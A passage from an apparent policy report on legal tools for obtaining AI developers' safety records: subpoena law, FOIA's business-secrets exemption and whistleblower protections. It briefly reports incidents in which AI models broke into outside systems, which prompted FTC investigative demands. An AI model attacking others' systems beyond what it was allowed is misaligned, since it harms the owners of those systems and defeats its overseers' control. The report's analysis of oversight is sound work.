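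First Choice sued in federal court under Section 1983, a civil rights statute that allows suits against state officials. The trial court dismissed the case, and a divided appeals court agreed, because no state court had yet ordered the charity to hand anything over. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in April 2026 because the demand alone could deter donors. Justice Gorsuch relied on the precedents that began with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Court had protected the civil rights group's membership list from the state. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that New Jersey had warned twice in the subpoena that First Choice could face contempt and other penalties. At the hearing, Justice Kagan doubted that an ordinary donor would be reassured that a court still had to approve the demand. A promise of confidentiality was not enough either, since hackers or careless staff can expose government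 files.

The ruling matters because First Choice risked losing its chance of federal review if it had to wait for the state to enforce the subpoena. A lawyer for the charity, writing as an advocate in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap*, argued that it would almost certainly have lost that chance, since a federal court would normally have to respect the state court's decision.

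The Supreme Court sent the case back without ruling on whether New Jersey may have the names. It also did not decide whether a subpoena recipient can go straight to federal court over other kinds of harm, such as the cost of a search or the loss of a trade secret. According to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the decision's reach beyond the First Amendment "remains to be developed".

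### Media Matters and the question of motive

A subpoena can also be unlawful because officials sent it to punish someone. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, reported that advertisements for major brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies stopped advertising there. In May 2025 the FTC, under its chair Andrew Ferguson, sent the group a civil investigative demand, the agency's name for this kind of administrative subpoena. The FTC was investigating whether Media Matters had colluded with advertisers in a boycott. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the agency demanded the group's budgets, its communications about labeling content as hate speech or misinformation, and every study the group had done of social media advertising, with the underlying data and code.

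Media Matters sued before the FTC tried to enforce the demand. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the agency had probably retaliated against it for its reporting, and blocked the demand. In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend her order. The majority noted that the FTC had not told Media Matters what law it might have broken or what conduct was under investigation, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The agency could still win by proving that it would have sent the demand even without the reporting. Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* reports that Judge Walker dissented and called the evidence of retaliation "sparse". The majority also stressed that the facts were unusual and so far undisputed, which limits how far other recipients can rely on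 the order.

The case ended without a full ruling. The appeals judges questioned the FTC's lawyer harshly on April 13, 2026, according to *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026). Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand, saying a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters accused the FTC of withdrawing to avoid losing. The two sides ended the appeal on May 1, and Media Matters dropped its suit on May 4, after the FTC agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. That promise gives Media Matters more protection than DHS's withdrawals give their targets, but other groups cannot enforce it.

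The FTC also dropped its demands to two media-rating services on April 16. One of them, NewsGuard, had already produced more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions with the agency's staff. NewsGuard could not recover the time it had spent complying, even though the FTC withdrew the demand, and it could not have recovered that time by winning in court later.

### The FTC's demands to AI companies

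On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them.

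The legal basis is the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The Act was not written for AI safety, and a model's attack on another company's servers does not obviously deceive consumers. The request for marketing materials may supply the connection, because the FTC can compare a company's safety promises to customers with its internal records. Under *Morton Salt*, the agency needs only a plausible link of this kind to obtain the records, not proof that anyone broke the law.

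A commissioner signs these demands under a resolution the Commission has already approved. The FTC adopted a broad resolution covering AI products in 2023 to speed up investigations involving them, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. But news reports do not identify which resolution authorized the 2026 demands. A recipient that objects must first petition the Commission itself, normally within 20 days. NewsGuard did so and lost. The FTC generally makes these petitions public, which could discourage a company about to sell shares from filing one.

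The FTC can also demand information without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct studies, to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked, among other things, how the companies used or shared personal information from users' conversations. The 2026 demands are more threatening because the agency can use the answers to prepare a lawsuit.

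OpenAI said publicly that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic, by contrast, told prospective investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The testimony demands went out on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. But OpenAI had received a similar demand for documents on the same day as Anthropic, and both companies had disclosed real incidents, which makes it less likely that the timing reflects hostility.

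*FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FTC also planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, as part of the investigation. METR has worked inside developers' systems and may hold details of their defenses. The FTC could therefore obtain a developer's secrets from METR, which has less money for lawyers, and the developer would have no guarantee of being notified. Developers might respond by showing outside testers less.

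METR may also have more reason than the companies to worry about the FTC's motive. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had recently attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good and with the risks of AI. Those attacks alone do not show that the FTC's interest in METR is retaliatory, since METR investigated one of the incidents and clearly has relevant records.

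### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has also issued subpoenas. Elon Musk sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its non-profit mission, and in 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven non-profit organizations, according to NBC News. Rule 45 allows a lawyer in a pending case to sign a subpoena to someone who is not a party. The requested information must be relevant and proportionate to the case, but no judge checks this unless someone objects.

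Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home that August. Encode was then supporting SB 53, the California bill that became the state's incident-reporting law. OpenAI wanted Calvin's communications about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate supporters of regulation. Tyler Johnston, founder of a small watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI demanded records of his contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about its restructuring. He later said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute.

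Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are routine in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding the groups that opposed it and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But Joshua Achiam, who led work on the company's mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

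OpenAI's explanation supports a narrow request, such as asking each group whether Musk had paid it or helped plan its campaign. It is much harder to see why a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure required Encode's messages about a safety bill. In the private unmasking cases, too, requests went well beyond the legitimate claims behind them. Calvin said that Encode objected and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter, so the ordinary rules worked to that extent. However, Encode had a lawyer on staff, and The Midas Project was tiny.

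The First Amendment can also limit subpoenas between private parties, because a court has to enforce them. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the campaign for California's ban on same-sex marriage did not have to give internal messages to the lawyers challenging the ban. A non-profit critic subpoenaed by OpenAI could cite that decision to resist handing over records of its strategy and contacts. *First Choice* would strengthen the critic's argument that the demand itself does harm. However, the critic could not sue OpenAI under Section 1983, because the company is not a state official.

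### Could a developer use First Choice to withhold safety records?

A developer probably could not claim the injury in *First Choice* for most safety records. The injury there was that donors might stop supporting a cause if the state learned their names. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon identifies no donors, and an incident log mainly records what a machine did. The developer may have good reasons to keep both confidential, but trade secrets and the expense of a search raise different legal questions. *Morton Salt* also gives corporations less privacy than individuals when an agency checks whether they are obeying the law.

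The developer would have a better claim over particular parts of its files. Suppose a state attorney general demanded all evaluation results, the names of employees who had raised concerns, and the company's messages with legislators and advocacy groups. *First Choice* would help protect the messages, and perhaps the names if the employees had joined a group or campaign. It would do little to protect the evaluation results, and a court could enforce the demand for those while refusing the rest. The claim over user conversations would be stronger than the claim over evaluation results but weaker than the claim over the messages. Users may have confided political or religious views, but the company would have to show that the demand threatened their freedom to speak or associate.

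A developer's options also depend on which official issues the demand. A developer could bring a Section 1983 suit against a state attorney general but not against the FTC. To stop a federal demand before enforcement, it would need another route into court, as Media Matters did. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Media Matters argued on May 1, 2026, that *First Choice* supported the trial judge's power to block the FTC early. Media Matters dropped its case three days later, and the appeals court never ruled on the point.

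Anthropic could instead allege retaliation, but it would need evidence that officials acted because of its speech. The officials could answer that they would have investigated the same incidents anyway. That answer is much stronger against a company whose models broke into other people's systems than it was against Media Matters, which had published an article.

Even a weak claim can help a company delay. King & Spalding expects *First Choice* to give recipients with a First Amendment objection more leverage to negotiate narrower demands and stronger confidentiality. Regulators may respond by asking for fewer names and explaining more precisely what they need, which would benefit donors and users. But a developer could also object on free speech grounds to disclosing a few sensitive messages, and withhold a whole set of incident records while the courts considered the objection. An agency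 could reduce that risk by demanding technical records separately from anything that identifies the company's supporters, critics or political contacts.

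## Freedom of information requests for company records held by government

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, lets any person request records from a federal agency. The requester doesn't have to be a citizen, suspect wrongdoing or give a reason, but must describe the records clearly enough for staff to find them. The Act covers records that agencies obtain from companies as well as those that officials write, as the Ninth Circuit explains in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025).

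Unlike a copyright owner seeking a subpoena, a person requesting records under the Freedom of Information Act does not have to swear to a purpose. But an official reads the records before release and decides whether any of the Act's nine exemptions allows the agency to withhold them. The official is not independent, because the records may embarrass the agency the official works for.

### From request to lawsuit: the Boeing 737 MAX

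Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane and Boeing changed its design. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the records the FAA was using to decide whether the plane could fly again.

An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. When Flyers Rights requested records from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency found thousands of pages, and the two sides narrowed the request to 86 records, according to Midpage's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021). The FAA then gave Boeing copies, and Boeing marked most of them as proprietary.

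Agencies generally have to notify a company and let it object before they release documents that may contain its business secrets. The company gets more reliable notice than most targets of copyright subpoenas, and it can influence what the agency releases. After the journalism professor Charles Seife requested a drug company's clinical trial reports, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the company spent much of August 2017 adding and removing redactions, according to the Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022).

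The agency next applies the exemptions. Exemption 4, which matters most for company records, covers trade secrets and other confidential commercial or financial information from outside the agency. If staff can separate the exempt passages from the rest of a document, they must release the rest. The FAA released some of the 737 MAX records with redactions and withheld others completely.

A requester who objects to a withholding can appeal within the agency and then sue. She can also sue if the agency misses its deadline. The agency has to justify what it withheld, but judges usually decide these cases on written statements from the agency and the company. The requester can't easily contradict those statements because she can't see the withheld text.

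Flyers Rights argued that the FAA and Boeing had promised to be open about the plane's return to service, but it lost in the trial court in 2021 and on appeal in 2023. The appeals court found those promises too general to commit anyone to releasing particular documents (Blutstein, *Court opinion issued June 30, 2023*, 2023). The court also let the FAA withhold two documents containing the agency's own comments, because releasing them would have revealed how Boeing had shown that it met the safety rules (Justia, *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA*, 2023).

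A request for company records held by government can take three years to reach a court ruling, even when it concerns beef labels. In July 2023, the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, asked the Agriculture Department for records on Tyson Foods' "climate friendly" beef. A judge ruled on August 24, 2026, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The department had missed the deadline for the group's internal appeal. It found about 215 more pages after the group sued, and another 58 after both sides had finished their written arguments.

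### Chrysler sues to stop a release

A company can also sue before the agency releases anything. On May 14, 1975, a defense agency told Chrysler that outsiders had requested records about equal employment at its Delaware plant. Chrysler objected nine days later. The agency decided the following week to release the records anyway, and Chrysler sued on the day set for the release.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. A company therefore can't sue under FOIA to keep its records secret. Chrysler also had no right to sue under the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. But it could use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions, to ask a court to block a release that would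 violate the Trade Secrets Act. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004), companies ordinarily rely on this argument in such "reverse-FOIA" suits.

These rules give officials a reason to be cautious about releasing records, because an official who releases a trade secret may be committing a crime, while one who withholds too much runs little personal risk. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, asked the Labor Department for several years of reports on the makeup of federal contractors' workforces. The department released the reports of every contractor that had not objected and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that had. The newsroom won on appeal in July 2025, but by then the newest of those reports, for 2020, were years old. The litigation continued after that ruling, according to Mitchell's *Ninth Circuit Decision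 on EEO-1 Reports Is In*.

### How nuclear operators kept their safety reports secret

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety. INPO collected reports of equipment failures and mistakes, including candid comments from plant employees, and sent its analyses to every operator. It also gave them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on the understanding that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

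In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the NRC for the reports. The NRC refused, arguing that releasing them would make it harder to get such information from INPO later.

Under a 1974 precedent called *National Parks*, business information was confidential if its release would probably either impair the government's ability to obtain such information or cause the company substantial competitive harm. The NRC struggled to prove impairment. An appeals panel sent the case back for evidence of how disclosure would affect the quality of the reports, and a second panel still found the evidence insufficient. The NRC also had a general power to demand such information, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), so INPO could not simply have stopped providing it.

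The full D.C. Circuit then changed the rule in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), voting seven to four to limit the *National Parks* test to information that companies have to provide. Under the decision, anything a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't customarily make it public. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the dissent. In March 1993, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993).

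The argument for secrecy was plausible, because an agency can demand a report but can't easily compel a plant worker to be candid in it. However, under the court's new rule, the NRC didn't have to prove that publication would stop the reporting. The court in *Critical Mass* treated that risk as a good reason for a general rule. It did not establish that disclosure stops voluntary safety reporting, though people often cite the case as if it did.

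Secrecy may also have left people living near nuclear plants unaware of safety problems that the operators knew about. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported in 1991 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sometimes skipped its own public notice about a safety problem if the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had already warned the industry. This had happened about 12 times in two years.

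### *Argus Leader* and the return of the harm test

Until 2019, companies that had to submit information still needed to show harm from its release. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each U.S. store received in food stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. An appeals court upheld an order to release the figures, and the department gave up. A grocery trade association then took over the case and won in the Supreme Court, according to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

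The Court discarded the *National Parks* test and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Business information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government with an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is essential, and in October 2019 the Justice Department told agencies that it was not currently required (McCarthy, Wolff and Sterling, 2019, *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader*). Justice Breyer agreed that *National Parks* should be discarded but thought the Court had gone too far. He wrote that the whole point of the Act is to give people information they can't otherwise get (Iowa Appeals).

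A second change makes withholding harder. Since 2016, an agency may use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. Congress adopted this rule because agencies were withholding records whose release would hurt nobody. The newspaper in *Argus Leader* had filed its request before the rule applied, so the Supreme Court did not consider the rule. As *Foreseeable Harm* (Pollack and Singh, 2023) explains, agencies had to show harm under *National Parks* before they could call required submissions confidential. *Argus Leader* removed harm from the definition of "confidential," so the 2016 rule now adds a requirement that the definition lacks.

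Courts have disagreed about what the 2016 rule requires agencies to show. In 2019 a federal trial court in California held that Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself. Disclosure always ends confidentiality, so on that reading the 2016 rule would add nothing. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., required real harm to the company's business that would also discourage others from giving the government similar information. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the California reading in Seife's case. It required the agency to show harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, but not to estimate that harm in dollars.

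That is the most convincing reading of the statute, but it helped Seife little. The drug company, Sarepta, submitted statements that competitors could use its data to design their own studies. One of Seife's experts conceded that part of the information had a "small incremental value to competitors", and the court counted this against Seife. The old test had required "substantial" harm. The public interest in disclosure was also unusually strong, because all the FDA reviewers who assessed the application had recommended against approving the drug and a senior official had overruled them. The court replied that FOIA has no exception for public health. The equivalent exemption in British law does require officials to weigh that interest.

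The 2026 Tyson ruling shows how easily a company can still meet the test in Washington. Judge Amit Mehta followed *Critical Mass* because Tyson had submitted its papers voluntarily, and he didn't require any assurance of secrecy. He accepted a Tyson executive's statement that rivals could copy its methods, even though Tyson had settled a separate consumer protection suit by agreeing not to claim for five years that its "Climate-Smart" beef produced lower emissions unless experts substantiated the claim. The Environmental Working Group, which brought both suits, had received the unredacted documents in the consumer protection case under a court order limiting their use, and later had to give them up.

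Requesters have had more success disputing whether information is "commercial". In the workforce case, the Ninth Circuit held that the word covers information that is made to be sold or that describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Counts of employees by job, sex and race fit neither description. In May 2026 the Sixth Circuit ordered a federal power company to release the substance of some documents about industry groups but let it withhold others, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley Auth* (2026). *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, a law review essay, argues that two recent appeals court decisions offer a way to limit the damage from *Argus Leader*. That may work for staffing figures, but it's less promising for safety records, because the Ninth Circuit listed records of a product's health and safety experience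 among the things courts treat as commercial.

### Who asks, and who pays

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, a record and 14% more than the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of them, largely because immigrants and their lawyers use FOIA to get the immigrants' files. Agencies released everything requested in about 10% of the requests they closed and part of it in 38%. They withheld everything under an exemption in 3% and found no records in 30%.

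Exemption 4 accounted for 0.68% of the exemptions agencies cited. Most requests have nothing to do with business information, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agencies withhold a company's safety report when somebody requests it.

Journalists are a small minority of requesters. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor, examined request logs from several agencies for her 2016 article *FOIA, Inc.* and found that businesses made more than two-thirds of the requests at the Securities and Exchange Commission and about three-quarters at the FDA. Some wanted to study competitors, while others collected government records in bulk and sold them. Kwoka did not consider this illegal or necessarily harmful, but thought agencies could reduce the burden of these requests by publishing the records that businesses routinely ask for.

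The public pays nearly all the cost of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Federal agencies spent $661 million on FOIA in fiscal 2025 and collected $2.5 million in fees, or roughly $400 in costs and $1.54 in fees per request processed. Agencies can charge businesses for searching, review and copying, but can charge journalists only for copying beyond the first 100 pages. Higher fees for commercial requesters would recover some of this cost without requiring officials to judge anyone's motives.

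Agencies' backlog of overdue FOIA requests rose 27% in a year to 339,671. Over the same period, the number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell 16%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In August 2025 the Energy Department announced that it would drop requests filed before October 2024 unless the requesters emailed to confirm that they were still interested, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

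### Requests as harassment

The best-known abuses involve researchers at public universities, whose emails are often open to requests under state or foreign records laws. Over a few days in July 2009, the University of East Anglia in England received about 60 requests concerning its climate research unit. Readers of a blog critical of the unit had used a template to ask for confidentiality agreements with different groups of countries. The requests were individually modest but together overwhelmed a small staff.

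The requesters also had legitimate complaints. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the British act, later found that the university had mishandled earlier requests, and in 2011 ordered it to release temperature data it had refused to share. If officials had treated the whole campaign as harassment, they would have protected the scientists' time but also helped the university keep information secret.

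In the United States, a group skeptical of climate science requested thousands of emails to and from the climatologist Michael Mann at the University of Virginia. In 2014, Virginia's highest court let the university withhold most of them under an exemption for unpublished research. More recently, University of Washington researchers who study election rumors have repeatedly had to search their emails to answer records requests, while political opponents accused them of helping the government censor Americans. Such requests take time from research and can make colleagues reluctant to write candidly. AI safety researchers at public universities could receive similar requests from a developer they criticize or from its supporters.

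FOIA has no general rule against harassing requests, but section 14 of the British act lets a public body refuse a "vexatious" one. In the leading case, Alan Dransfield had sent Devon County Council a long series of letters and requests about lightning protection and other safety matters, and the council refused his fairly simple request for documents about a footbridge. A tribunal thought the council should have answered, but a higher tribunal disagreed in 2012 because of that history. It told officials to consider the burden of a request, the requester's motive, the value of the information, and any harassment or distress to staff. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2015, but stressed that the standard for finding a request vexatious is high. It focused on whether the requester had any reasonable basis for thinking the information would be valuable.

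This rule is useful to an office facing 60 copies of one letter. It also carries a serious risk, because someone who keeps asking about a danger may be right, even if they are also obsessive. In 2015 Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, used Michigan's records law to obtain emails showing that state officials had dismissed warnings about lead in the city of Flint's drinking water. Officials who resented him might well have called his persistence vexatious. Requesters in Britain can appeal such a refusal, but the information may no longer be useful by the time the appeal is decided.

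The British act has a less subjective safeguard, a cost limit. A public body can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600 for central government or £450 for most other bodies. It can add together the costs of related requests from people acting as a campaign. Officials can abuse cost estimates too, but an outsider can check an estimate more easily than a requester's motives.

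### What a requester could learn about AI developers

FOIA covers only records that a federal agency has. Most safety records never leave the developer, and the incident reports and summaries that California and New York require go to state offices, under statutes with their own secrecy provisions.

The Federal Trade Commission will hold many company records if Anthropic and OpenAI comply with the demands it sent them in October 2026. But the FTC Act exempts material from FOIA if a company supplies it under compulsion during an investigation into whether it broke the law, or voluntarily to avoid such compulsion. A request for these records would therefore fail before any arguments about commercial harm were considered. Even without a special statute, a subpoena doesn't make a company's records public. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let the Department of Veterans Affairs withhold records that its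 inspector general had subpoenaed from a consulting company (Blutstein, 2024, *Court opinion issued Aug. 13, 2024*).

Requesters can do better by asking for what other people told the agency about a company. In 2025 the magazine *WIRED* requested consumer complaints to the FTC that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200. Most were routine, but several people described delusions or paranoia that they blamed on the chatbot. Such complaints can't establish what caused the harm, but they give outsiders a lead that doesn't depend on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI would also have trouble claiming them as its trade secrets.

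OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. Because the agreements were voluntary, *Critical Mass* would probably protect any internal evaluation or description of safeguards that the companies gave the institute and normally keep private, at least in Washington's federal courts. The companies would have a weaker claim that evaluation results are trade secrets. The D.C. Circuit limits that term to information about how a company makes its product, and held in 2001 that the performance of airbags did not qualify. But the results would still count as confidential commercial information, which is enough for the agency to withhold them.

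The requester's best target may be the institute's own test results. Exemption 4 covers information obtained from outside the agency, and a government tester who records how a model behaves creates new information. The developer could answer, as Boeing did, that the results would reveal its confidential methods. The institute could also cite a separate exemption for internal deliberations. A judge might order the institute to release the scores and withhold the details that would help someone defeat the model's safeguards.

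The choice of court could also matter. A requester may sue in Washington, D.C., in the district where she lives, or in the district where the agency keeps the records. If an agency held a count of how many employees could use a powerful unreleased model, a Californian could argue that the count isn't commercial information under the Ninth Circuit's definition, though that argument would not get her an incident log.

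Disclosure could also leave the government with less information, because AI developers can stop volunteering it, unlike airlines and drug companies, which need federal approval. If the institute began publishing what developers gave it in confidence, developers could limit the institute to the same models the public uses. A law requiring the submissions would remove that option, but Congress would also have to authorize publication, because otherwise the Trade Secrets Act would still give developers grounds to sue.

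## Whistleblower channels

Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get a safety record that never leaves the developer. But an employee who has read the record can tell an official that it exists and what it says. Outsiders usually have to guess whether such a record exists.

Whistleblower laws protect or pay people who volunteer information their employer would prefer to keep private, but don't order anyone to disclose it. The legal test therefore applies to the whistleblower, and usually depends on what she believed and whether she had good reason to believe it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower protections in more than fifty federal statutes. Some only let an employee sue over retaliation, while others also offer rewards.

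### Protection, rewards and private suits

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program (2010) | False Claims Act (1863) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Employees of public companies and their contractors | Anyone, including investors and competitors | Anyone who knows of fraud against the government |
| What must they believe or show? | A reasonable belief that the company committed certain frauds or broke an SEC rule | A reasonable belief in a possible securities violation | Specific facts about a false claim for government money |
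| Whom may they tell? | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC | A federal court and the Justice Department, in a sealed complaint |
| What happens next? | The company or agency decides whether to investigate | SEC staff screen the tip | The department takes over the suit, leaves it to the whistleblower or seeks dismissal |
| What does retaliation cost the employer? | Reinstatement, back pay and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs |
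| What is the reward? | None | 10% to 30% of the penalties collected | Up to 30% of the money recovered |

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Act, an employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of these cases. Employees won 3.6% of those decided at the department's investigation stage and 6.5% of those that reached an administrative judge. Some complaints were surely weak, but Moberly also found that officials had misapplied the burden of proof to the employees' disadvantage.

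Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The program pays for original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. About 38% of award recipients in fiscal 2024 were outsiders, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The SEC must keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, and it removes potentially identifying details from its published award orders.

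Under the False Claims Act, a private person called a relator sues in the government's name. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. If the department takes over the case, it can ask the judge to dismiss it even if the relator objects, and the judge must grant the request in all but exceptional cases. A defendant that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation.

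### How courts moved the boundaries

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him. He had missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline, so he sued under Dodd-Frank, which allows more time. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission" (the SEC), and Somers had told only his managers.

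That ruling gives an employee a reason to contact the SEC before telling her manager, but under its award rules the SEC may pay more to someone who first used the company's own reporting system. In fiscal 2024 the SEC paid more than $37 million to a person whose persistent internal complaints had led an employer to investigate itself and report the misconduct.

The Supreme Court was more helpful to employees in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray analyzed mortgage bonds for the bank UBS and had to certify that his published reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS fired him in 2012. He won a jury verdict, but an appeals court overturned it because the trial judge had not required him to prove that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee doesn't have to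 prove intent to retaliate, only that the whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

This rule puts most of the burden of proof on the employer, which knows why it made the decision. Murray has not yet received any money under the rule. In February 2025 the appeals court overturned his verdict again, this time because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely for the jury. He then faced a new trial, 13 years after losing his job.

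The False Claims Act faces a more basic challenge, over whether the Constitution lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. In 2019 Dr. Clarissa Zafirov sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they had given Medicare false diagnosis codes to obtain higher payments. The government left the case to her. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed it, ruling that these whistleblowers, called relators, are officers of the United States whom the President must appoint. The Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision on September 1, 2026. The court reasoned in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (Law.co, 2026) that an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator's role lasts for one case, pays at most a single award and can't pass to a successor. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

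Relators can therefore continue to sue, but the Eleventh Circuit told the trial judge to consider two remaining arguments: that the President has too little control over relators, and that the Constitution reserves this kind of enforcement for the executive branch. Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit's Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the issue. The Court needs four votes to accept a case. The Fifth Circuit has a similar challenge pending, although its full court upheld private suits in 2001. The Third Circuit heard another in March 2026, then sent the case to a mediator, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

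A legislature that wants to reward AI whistleblowers could avoid this risk by copying the SEC program, in which the agency itself decides whether to bring a case.

### What whistleblowers have achieved, and what it cost them

By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. It awarded $255 million in fiscal 2024 but just over $60 million in fiscal 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Much of the variation comes from a few very large awards, such as the roughly $98 million that two people shared in 2024.

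Relators have also recovered large sums for the government. The Justice Department reported that they filed 979 new suits in fiscal 2024. Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $2.9 billion that year, including more than $2.4 billion from suits that relators had started.

These totals don't show whether rewards bring out information that would otherwise have stayed hidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and relators can collect rewards, but only 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, though health care employees may also find fraud easier to spot.

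The same study found that 82% of the employees identified by name had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Most of the frauds came before Sarbanes-Oxley, and the figure excludes whistleblowers who stayed anonymous, so it probably overstates the risk for someone who reports confidentially today. It still helps explain why a promise of back pay may not persuade a well-paid employee to speak.

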